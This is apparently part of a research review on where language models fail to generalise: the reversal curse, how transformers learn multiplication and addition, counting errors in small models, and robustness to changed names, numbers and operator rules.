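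## Recalling a learned fact in the reverse direction

A language model can fail to recall a fact it has learned when a question reverses the fact's order, a failure called the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" could not answer "Who is B?"

Berglund et al. (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*. Thirty facts put the name first and thirty put the description first, each in 30 wordings. When a question followed the order used in training, the largest model gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 96.7% of the time. When the question reversed the order, it was right at most 0.1% of the time. For the facts with the name first, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random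 one, so it had not even partly learned the reverse. The training data also included thirty other facts in both orders, from which the model could have learned that such sentences can be reversed.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they asked for the child of each parent it had named, it was right only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This is a less direct test, because outsiders don't know what GPT-4's training text contained and the second question covered only facts that GPT-4 could already recall forwards.

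### Newer models

The gap is smaller in newer models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Direct questions asked for the item that comes later in the source text, and reverse questions asked for the earlier one. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it could complete in their original context when asked directly, and 74% when asked in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap fell from 9 points to 2. But its training text may have stated many of these facts in both orders, so the results don't show that GPT-5 can reverse a fact it has seen in only one order.

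Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models showing the reversal curse know the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it. But a multiple-choice question supplies the missing name. A model asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club can see "Oasis" among the options and answer the direct question of where Oasis first played. Reasoning might help in the same way, by letting the model write down possible bands and check each one.

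### What training rewards

The simplest explanation is that training never asks for the reverse. A language model learns "A is B" by increasing

log p(A) + log p(is | A) + log p(B | A is).

When a model trains on a sentence of the form "A is B", no term in the training loss contains the probability of A given B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but that nothing pushes the model to add information about A to its representation of B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a similar explanation. In principle, one could recover A by checking how strongly each possible name predicts B, but a model does not run that search when it answers a question.

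Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested whether models fail at reversal because they don't learn how words like "father" and "son" relate. They trained small models from scratch on facts about invented people. After training on "A is the father of B", the models answered "Who is the son of A?" with over 95% accuracy in the best settings, although the data never stated that fact. They did much worse on "Who is the father of B?", which uses the same relation as the training sentence but has the earlier name as its answer. The gap was similar for symmetric relations such as "friend", so the order of the names mattered more than the meaning of the relation.

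Models trained to fill in missing words are less prone to the reversal curse. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), one such model, GLM, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated which missing words matter. They trained some models to predict masked words from the text on both sides. They trained others to predict one token at a time, using a masked copy of each sentence followed by the full sentence. The table shows accuracy on reversed facts.

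| Facts | Text on both sides | Masked copy first | A never masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, the models still had to predict B and the relation, but never had to predict A from them. This is strong evidence that, with these training methods, models need practice predicting A to recall the fact in reverse.

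### When the fact is in the prompt

Models can usually reverse a fact that appears in their prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning, using Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities. Gemini 1.5 Flash was almost perfect on reversed facts when the training sentences were in its prompt, but its accuracy was near zero when it was fine-tuned on them instead.

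The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to four names, so guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it had learned which names tend to follow a description and always gave those names higher probabilities. The correct names had only come before descriptions in training.

A model can answer the reverse question when the original sentence is in its prompt, because attention can match the film title in the question to the same title in the sentence and retrieve the director's name from nearby. After fine-tuning, the model must instead rely on weights that make the title more likely to follow the name.

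Models also have to learn to reverse a relation stated in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested their models on prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", using names that did not appear in training. Accuracy was near zero with 2,000 groups of invented people in the training data, but reached 95% with 10,000 groups and ten versions of each group's description. With only one version of each description, accuracy was 13.5%.

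Lampinen and colleagues found that the prompt's advantage was smaller for comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense lowered accuracy. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" might infer that eagles are birds partly because it has also learned that eagles have wings.

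### The binding account

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the reversal curse to how models encode concepts. Suppose a model learns that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone. When Mary is the subject of a question, the lower layers build an encoding of her from her name. When she is the answer, the upper layers build an encoding that will produce her name. If the two encodings are unrelated, what the model learned about Mary as an answer does not help when she is the subject. Small transformers have a similar problem with bridge entities.

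They also blame entanglement, which here means that learning about one concept disturbs another. Suppose a layer encodes two people as a = Vα and b = Vβ, where V is a shared weight matrix and α and β are the activities of its neurons. If g_a and g_b are the gradients of the training loss with respect to the two encodings, a training step of size η changes a by

Δa = −η(‖α‖² g_a + (α·β) g_b).

If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² = 2 and α·β = 1, so b's gradient counts half as much as a's own in the change to a. Similar names are likely to produce overlapping activity in the model, so it has more trouble learning about those people separately.

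Wang and Sun first used a single learnable vector, rather than a name, for each person and relation. They trained ordinary transformers on facts in both directions about one group of people, and in only one direction about another. When tested on the reversals missing from the second group, the models had a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. When each person instead had a two-token name, and ten people shared each token, accuracy was 0.0% at every depth tested.

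The researchers then built a model with a joint-embedding predictive architecture. Its lower layers turn a name into a vector. Its upper layers are trained to predict the vector that the lower layers would give the answer, and to distinguish it from other people's vectors. Mary therefore has the same encoding whether she is the subject or the answer. This model could reverse facts it had seen in one direction, but its performance fell as it got deeper and as more people shared each part of a name.

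Replacing one block in the lower layers with a memory layer improved reverse recall considerably. This is a very wide layer in which only a few units are active at once, so each name gets an almost separate encoding. A wider standard network with nearly as many parameters in its lower layers improved only slightly, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain. Adding the memory layer to an ordinary transformer did not overcome the reversal curse, which suggests that inconsistent encodings are the more basic obstacle. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their design depends on knowing where each name ends and on each name referring to only one person.

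### Telling the two accounts apart

Wang and Sun's models without names could reverse a fact without having practised predicting A from B for that fact, which suggests that the training objective is not the whole explanation. Their new architecture is weaker evidence, because it changes both what the model predicts and how it encodes people.

In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 27 transformers to predict the next token in the same data, varying only the weight decay and the random seed. The data described 1,000 invented families, but for half of them it stated only who people's sons and daughters were, never who their fathers and mothers were. Models trained with little weight decay failed to infer the missing parents. Among those trained with more, some inferred them almost perfectly and others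 still failed. All the models had the same training objective, so the objective alone cannot explain why only some of them succeeded.

In a successful model, a probe could identify relations in the middle layers with a score of the form

f(s, o) = sᵀMo,

where s and o are the hidden states for two people and M is a matrix for the relation. Since sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs, transposing M gives the inverse relation. Kim and colleagues confirmed that the transposed matrix for "husband" could identify wives. The probe's accuracy exceeded 95% in this model and stayed low in a model that failed. When they edited the name of someone's husband, successful models usually updated the facts about his wife and children too, but the others almost never did. This supports the representational account, although the researchers didn't disrupt the structure to test whether reversal depends on it.

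Coda-Forno and colleagues' results suggest that models can also reverse facts without a shared encoding. In their models, the hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe could not reliably distinguish such pairs from some kinds of mismatched pair. They infer that the models store the two directions as separate entries. The evidence is limited because they measured the hidden states just before the models produced different answers, so some distance was inevitable.

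A more direct test would penalise an ordinary language model for encoding a name differently as subject and as answer, without training it to predict A from B. Its accuracy on reversed facts should rise if inconsistent encodings are the main cause of the failure, and stay near zero if the main cause is the lack of training to predict A from B.

### Reversed and augmented training text

The most direct remedy is to train on the missing order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen pieces such as names intact. The sentence about Daphne Barrington would become "*A Journey Through Time* of director the is Daphne Barrington". With the same amount of computation, these models did far better than standard ones on reversal tasks. Golovneva and colleagues argue that even the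 whole internet has too few reversed examples, because most facts rarely appear in it.

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training sentences, then added them to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on reversed celebrity facts rose to about the level the model reached when the training sentences were in its prompt. The method trains a model on inferences it can make when it has the sentences in its prompt, so that it can later recall those inferences without the sentences.

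These successes show that a transformer's weights can store a fact in both directions, which favours the coverage explanation. They don't show that the model has learned a general rule of reversal. Berglund and colleagues added thirty facts in both orders to the training data, but this didn't help the model reverse the others. Coda-Forno and colleagues used artificial data that included everything except the reverses of 200 facts, and models given standard next-token training still scored near zero on those reverses. On SCAN, by contrast, seeing many other verbs in longer commands helped models with "jump".

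Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried adding statements with no new information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". They proved that this can work in a one-layer transformer, assuming that it encodes "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites. A simplified version with one couple shows why. Let the columns be the input, Alice or Bob, and the rows the output in the same order. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the lower-left weight, and the identity statements set the diagonal:

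| | Alice as input | Bob as input |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice as output** | 1 | x |
| **Bob as output** | 1 | 1 |

The training data do not determine x, the weight needed to get from Bob to Alice. But gradient descent favours a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which here is √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|). This falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1, so training tends to produce the reverse link. Without the identity statements, the diagonal is zero and the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest at x = 0, so x stays at zero.

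In a pretrained Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy on reversed facts about invented couples from zero to about 50%, but only when Ma and colleagues replaced "The name of Alice is Alice" with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". That wording trains the model to produce Alice's name after "wife", so the result is compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the model must be trained to predict A. Accuracy was nearly 100% with single-token names but only 10% with three-token names, which fits Wang and Sun's view that building concepts from names is part of the difficulty.

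### The comparison with people

People also recall some things better in one direction. Reciting the alphabet backwards is slow, and Berglund and colleagues cite several experiments in which people found backward recall harder than forward. One could therefore argue that the reversal curse is an ordinary feature of memory rather than a failure to generalise.

Berglund and colleagues reply that they know of no effect in people as stark as the one in their models. Reciting a sequence backwards is also a different task from reversing a fact. Learning the alphabet means learning the order of its letters, whereas the word order of a sentence about a film's director doesn't affect who directed it. Someone who had read thirty versions of the sentence about Daphne Barrington might struggle to recall her name, but would probably recognise it more often than chance.

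The comparison is more plausible for newer models. Calderon and colleagues liken their results to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, or recognising an answer one could not recall. GPT-5's modest gap could reflect a similar difficulty with recall, but the measurement doesn't isolate facts that appeared in only one order in the model's training data. Teaching people and current models the same invented facts, each in a single order, would give a fairer comparison.

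## Arithmetic and counting

Anyone who can multiply single digits, add and carry can multiply numbers of any length. Language models do each of these steps well, so a model that gets 7 × 8 right and 7,318 × 8,264 wrong has probably failed to combine them. Arithmetic is a cleaner test of this ability than questions about people and films, where the model may lack one of the facts.

### Matching familiar subcalculations

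In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave multiplication problems to the leading models of early 2023. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the smallest problems and fell almost to zero as the numbers approached five digits.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, which were most of the possible problems up to a certain size. It was then nearly perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when they trained it to write out every step, and when they trained it for far longer in the hope of grokking, where a model starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

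To find out what the models had learned, Dziri and colleagues broke each problem into its steps. For 7 × 49, the steps are 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, then 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. For every intermediate result, they counted how often the whole chain of steps leading to it had occurred in the training data. These chains had occurred much more often for problems that the models got right. The researchers concluded that transformers match familiar subcalculations instead of applying a general procedure.

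This correlation doesn't establish the conclusion, because numbers with many zeros produce both common subcalculations and easy problems. Stronger evidence comes from four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the model's training. Of the solutions that reached the correct answer, 82.3% contained at least one wrong step, so the written steps can't have been the whole source of those answers.

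The paper also argues that long calculations are bound to fail. If each of n independent steps goes wrong with probability ε, all of them are right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a calculation of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. But at 0.01% it succeeds 99% of the time, so the argument depends on the error rate not falling.

### A small transformer that learned to multiply

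Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared two transformers with the same two-layer design, both trained on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. The first trained only on questions and answers, and it got fewer than 1% of new problems right. The second also trained on written steps at first, but the researchers removed eight tokens of the steps after each pass through the data until only the answer was left. It got every test problem right without writing any steps.

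Both models wrote the units digit first. The table works out the last four digits of 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965.

| Digit | Products of digit pairs | Carry in | Running sum | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1×5 = 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tens | 3×5 + 1×1 = 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 = 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| Thousands | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 = 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |

If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, the running sum for digit k is

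ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ (over all pairs with i + j = k) + ⌊ĉₖ₋₁ / 10⌋.

The last digit of the running sum goes into the answer and the rest carries over. The thousands digit depends on all eight digits of the question, but the running sum of 49 is enough to determine both the 9 to write and the 4 to carry.

The successful model prepares for this while it is still reading the second number. Each first-layer attention head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about the pair at the current position. When the model writes a digit, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. For the hundreds digit above, 3×5 is at one position, 3×1 and 1×0 are at another, and the pairs that produce the carry are at a third. Bai and colleagues call this caching partial products, but each head stores a weighted average of the two digits' vectors, so a later step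 still has to compute the product.

A linear probe could read the running sum from the second layer of this model much more accurately than from that of the failed model. In the failed model, changing a digit of the question often had no effect on middle digits of the answer that should have depended on it. The failed model never assembled this information, so the failure was not one of routing.

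The failed model learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost immediately, then the hundreds digit, but never learned the four in between. A 12-layer model got stuck at the same point. This is probably because ordinary training rewards the model only for writing the right digit. A model that has found three of the four products for the thousands digit is hardly better at predicting the 9 than one that has found none, so training does little to guide it towards the fourth.

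The repair was to train two second-layer heads to predict the running sum as well. The new training loss was

L = L_LM + λ · average of (z − ĉ)²,

where L_LM is the usual loss, z is the heads' prediction and λ sets the weight of the extra term. With a target of 49, a prediction of 44 is better than one of 4, so the model gets credit for each product it includes. With this signal, the two-layer model reached 99% without seeing any written steps, and it developed a similar pattern of storage.

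The repair is strong evidence that the training method caused the failure, since a model with the same architecture, trained on the same problems, succeeded once the training signal changed. It is weaker evidence for the exact diagnosis, because the running sum is most of the answer, and teaching it would probably help whatever the obstacle was. The test problems also had four digits, like those in training, so there is no evidence that either successful model can multiply longer numbers, which is where GPT-3 failed.

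### Changing the layout

Bai and colleagues describe the obstacle as long-range dependency, the need to combine digits that are far apart. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, replies that this difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a line. Wei placed the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a 321-parameter network to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network solved every test problem, including those with 4,096-bit numbers. Transformers given the same grid learned the single-step rule perfectly but failed when applying it repeatedly to larger grids.

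The grid makes the task much easier because it supplies every partial product before the network starts. The network also takes more steps for longer numbers, whereas a transformer that answers directly has a fixed number of layers. Wei accepts that the dependency exists for a transformer reading digits in a line, so the two papers disagree more about multiplication than about transformers.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, took a similar approach with a pretrained model of 0.8 billion parameters. Ordinary software lays out the problem as on paper and gives the model three cells at a time, such as a 5, a 6 and an empty carry. The model outputs the digit to write and the carry, here 1 and 1, without access to its earlier steps. Only 2,446 such inputs can arise, and after training the model handled all of them correctly. A computer-checked proof shows that every run is then exact for numbers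 of any length, provided that the software presents only those inputs and follows the right procedure. The combined system is fully systematic, but the software supplies the procedure for combining the steps.

### Current models

For comparison, Mohsenvand gave ten other language models 220 long sums and products, apparently without tools. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right, up to 20 digits by 20 digits, and made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test updated in June 2026, three slightly older models were right on all 35 attempts at products of up to nine digits.

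These results contradict the prediction that transformers will fail on long multiplication. Two random 20-digit numbers have almost certainly never appeared together in training text, so the models cannot be recalling whole answers. They may still be matching familiar steps, because writing out the work turns a long problem into many short ones.

Models were much less accurate without written steps as recently as 2025. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8% of its multiplication problems right with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. Written steps don't guarantee a correct answer. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 and found the correct partial products, 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898.

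### Three accounts of addition

Researchers have studied how models add small numbers in a single pass, without writing anything. Take 36 + 59 = 95.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They examined four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, and found that individual neurons in the MLP blocks respond to simple numerical patterns and raise the scores of matching answers. For example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, so for 226 − 68 it raises the scores of the right answer, 158, and of nearby numbers. For 36 + 59, one neuron might favour sums in the nineties, another multiples of five and a third odd numbers, and 95 is the only number that fits all three patterns.

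About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour, and the researchers could assign 91% of them to a recognisable pattern. When they silenced all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. This is good causal evidence that the heuristics contribute to the answers. A drop this modest is expected if several heuristics support each answer.

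Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, instead describe how the models encode the numbers. In their account, numbers lie on a helix, a curve that circles as it rises, and the model constructs the helix for a + b from those for a and b. On a circle that repeats every ten, each unit is 36 degrees and the position gives the last digit. The number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. A network can add the angles without measuring them, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. The height of the curve gives the approximate size of the sum.

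In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the size of the total, and the other worked out its last digit exactly from the 6 and the 9. The estimate can be quite rough because the last digit rules out most of the nearby numbers. If the estimate is 92, give or take five, the only candidate ending in 5 is 95.

These accounts are largely compatible. The helix encodes numbers, and a neuron that responds to even numbers or to a certain range can derive that property from it. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic encodings as part of the mechanism and think many of the heuristics rely on them. The rough and exact paths could then be two groups of these heuristics, though nobody has shown this in a single model.

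Models' mistakes in multiplication give some further support for separate encodings of size and remainder. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models that had to answer directly, with accuracy ranging from 25% to 61%. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, its answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, it was still odd or even like the correct digit 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance, so the model might write 6 instead of 4 but rarely 5. This pattern was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma. The successful model in Bai and colleagues' experiment also encoded whether a digit was odd or even along a separate direction, but Bolton and colleagues did not examine hidden states.

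### Whether heuristics can be systematic

Nikankin and colleagues place the heuristics between an algorithm and memorisation. A rule such as "an even number plus an odd number is odd" applies to every such pair, including pairs the model has never seen, so it is more than a memorised answer. Disabling one heuristic also impairs the model on a whole class of problems, not just a single one. A set of heuristics could even be fully systematic within a range of numbers if each were active whenever its condition held and together they always singled out one answer.

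Llama 3 8B's heuristics do not meet this standard. Some neurons stay inactive on problems that fit their pattern. On the problems the model got wrong, the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker than on those it got right. The wrong answers didn't come from a shortage of heuristics, since those problems had more matching neurons on average.

The heuristics also work only within a limited range. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a sum near 15,000, and the experiment covered only single-token numbers, which go up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B. Addition is also a weak test of role–filler binding, because swapping the two numbers doesn't change the answer. The heuristics therefore give the model limited behavioural systematicity, with no obvious way to extend it to longer numbers.

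Larger models do add much longer numbers, so they need some way of repeating steps and carrying. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from 2025 on sums of up to 100 digits. All became less accurate as the numbers grew, except one that could run code. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of the errors made by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. One was shifting a number sideways before adding. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three and did better when the length was a multiple of three, so the way a model splits numbers into tokens may be part of the cause.

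The second kind occurred at close carries, where a column adds to 9 and the model carries anyway, or adds to 10 and it doesn't. Bolton and colleagues describe an explanation by Wen and colleagues, in which the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 47 + 52, the units add to 9, so the estimated carry is 0.9. A little noise can push this to 1, making the answer 109 instead of 99.

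Bie and colleagues found that these slips were largely independent of each other, so a sum with n close carries is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of a slip on each. With 20 close carries and a 1% chance of a slip on each, the model would get 82% of sums right. Dziri and colleagues predicted this kind of accumulation. It suggests that the models had a general procedure for carrying but executed it unreliably.

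### A candidate routing failure in counting

Counting is simpler than addition, but some small models still get it wrong in regular ways. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. The 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 answered 10. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Each word was a single token, so awkward tokenisation did not cause the errors.

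Venkatesh argues that the failing models represent the right count internally, but that a late MLP block replaces it with a fixed wrong number.

The first uses a linear probe. Venkatesh ran each model on 13 prompts, each containing a list of 3 to 15 repeated words, and saved the hidden state at the last token. The probe predicted each list's length after training on the other 12. In Llama-3.2-1B, its R² (1 is perfect prediction) was above 0.99 at every layer after the initial embedding.

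The second step uses the logit lens to see which number scores highest before and after each block. In Llama-3.2-1B, 12 scores highest on entering layer 14 of 16 and after that layer's attention block, but the MLP block changes the top number to 8, where it stays. In Llama-3.2-3B, an MLP block in layer 26 of 28 changes the top number from 10 to 14. Across the three failing models, the wrong answer becomes fixed at 85–93% of the network's depth.

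The third step is ablation. For the smaller Llama model, Venkatesh set the output of the MLP block to zero. For the larger one, replacing the block's output with its average on lists of different words worked best. The table shows the models' answers.

| Words in list | Llama 1B, intact | Llama 1B, block zeroed | Llama 3B, block averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
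| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the block corrects no answers and makes the only correct one wrong. The block influences the output, but these results don't show that it was suppressing a correct count. In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, the answers closely track the length of the list once the block's usual contribution is removed, and none is off by more than one. This is the study's best evidence for a routing failure.

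The format of the list also affects the answer. Llama-3.2-3B correctly answers 10 when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separate the apples, and the block that had favoured the wrong answer now favours the right one. Llama-3.2-1B still answers 8 with commas, but it correctly counts ten repetitions of "1" or "0". The paper contradicts itself on Qwen2.5-1.5B, reporting in one place that commas correct the answer and in another that they do not.

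### Count or position

The probe result is weaker than an R² of 0.99 suggests. In all 13 prompts, the number of apples equals the length of the list, and each extra apple moves the last token one place further along. A probe that reads the token's position would score as well as one that reads a count. Testing on the prompt left out of training doesn't rule this out, because position and count follow the same pattern there. Cao and Wang's audit of role–filler binding compared the two kinds of information directly, but this study has no such control.

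When every word is "apple", the length alone gives the correct answer. A model that encodes the length but wrongly answers 8 has therefore failed to use helpful information, even if it never counted anything. But this is a routing failure only if the next step would normally use a position signal, which is uncertain.

The logit lens results raise another doubt. In Llama-3.2-1B, the leading number at the input to layer 14 is 12 for every list tested from 8 to 15 words, so the number that the MLP block displaces is usually wrong too. In Llama-3.2-3B, the leading number before the decisive block is 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words, so it is correct only for lists of 10. Venkatesh concludes that the block receives the same input regardless of length, but that can't be literally true if the probe can recover the length from that input. More likely, the input encodes the length, but this has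 little effect on the scores for number words.

A simple control would keep every list at 15 words and vary how many of them are "apple". The study includes some prompts of this kind, mostly with ten-word lists. All five models answered incorrectly on a list of nine apples with a banana in fifth place when spaces separated the words. Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, as a model relying on the length of the list would. Applying the existing probe to this prompt would show whether its output is 9 or 10, but Venkatesh does not report doing so.

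Venkatesh interprets the banana error as a second routing failure, because in 10 of the model's 36 layers the banana received two to four times as much attention as a typical apple. But the extra attention doesn't establish that the model left the banana out of its count, and calling the error a routing failure would require evidence that the model had reached a count of nine.

Venkatesh cites two other studies of counting from 2026. Datta and colleagues studied how Llama and Qwen models count characters, and found that the correct count appears early, but later layers suppress it. This agrees with the routing account and could be better evidence for it, because the number of times a letter occurs in a word doesn't simply follow the word's length. Hasani and colleagues concluded from attention patterns that a transformer's depth limits how far it can count.

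Both could be right. Depth may limit how high a model can count, while a late MLP block may corrupt some of the counts below that limit. Ablating the late block could distinguish the two causes, because it can restore a count the model has already computed but not one it never reached.

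## Applying a known rule to new names, numbers and symbols

A model that adds and multiplies reliably may still fail to apply a familiar method when the names or numbers in a problem change. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models for this weakness in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics questions, and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers.

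Accuracy varied from one set of new versions to another, by around 15 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini, even though the steps of each solution stayed the same. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical set of new versions, perhaps because some of the originals had leaked into their training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o.

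Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem reduced accuracy the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy by over 65%, and o1-preview also did significantly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

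### How much of the drop was real

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of new names and numbers on 20 of the open models. The 50 versions of a problem are not independent, since an easy problem tends to be easy in every version. They therefore fitted

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βV + uₜ,

where p is the chance of a correct answer, V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and uₜ allows for the difficulty of problem t. The effect of a new version, β, differed significantly from zero in only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in half of those eight.

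With only 100 original problems, such a test could easily miss a real drop of a few points. Długosz and colleagues also left out the irrelevant clauses, so their criticism does not apply to the largest drops. Arithmetic does not fully explain the smaller ones. In five of the eight models, the effect stopped being significant when the prompt asked for code that an interpreter could run, but also when the prompt merely presented its worked examples differently. An interpreter cannot correct a model's misreading of a problem, and *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a method that solves problems by writing code was the least robust to new names and numbers.

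*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) turned 100 problems into 4,473 tests and gave them to four models. The stronger models withstood paraphrases, typing errors and changes of layout. Irrelevant context pushed GPT-4o-mini below 80% of its normal accuracy, but not Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four models fell below that threshold when the prompt contained contradictory instructions, although it is debatable whether following an instruction to override the task is a mistake.

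*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 alterations to problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. But all the models handled substituted wording relatively well, and the open models had the most trouble with distorted or visually encoded text, which tests reading more than the use of a rule. GPT-6.2 Astra also handled the renamed and reordered questions in *Humanity's First Exam* well. New names and numbers alone no longer seem to be much of an obstacle for the best models.

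### Rules that contradict what a model has learned

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both changed rules and unfamiliar symbols. They gave 11 models short programs, along with a full set of formal rules for running them, and asked for the final values of the variables. In one condition, the rules swapped the meanings of common operators, so that "+" meant subtraction and x = 5 + 2 set x to 3. In another, the rules gave the operators' usual meanings to letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely encountered. Most of the models could match the rules to English descriptions almost perfectly, so they could read the notation.

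The table shows the percentage of programs that three of the best models got right.

| Model | Programs | Usual symbols | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | Written by people | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| GPT-5-mini | Written by people | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written by people | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| QwQ 32B | Randomly generated | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | Randomly generated | 51 | 14 | 23 |
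| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Randomly generated | 69 | 26 | 49 |

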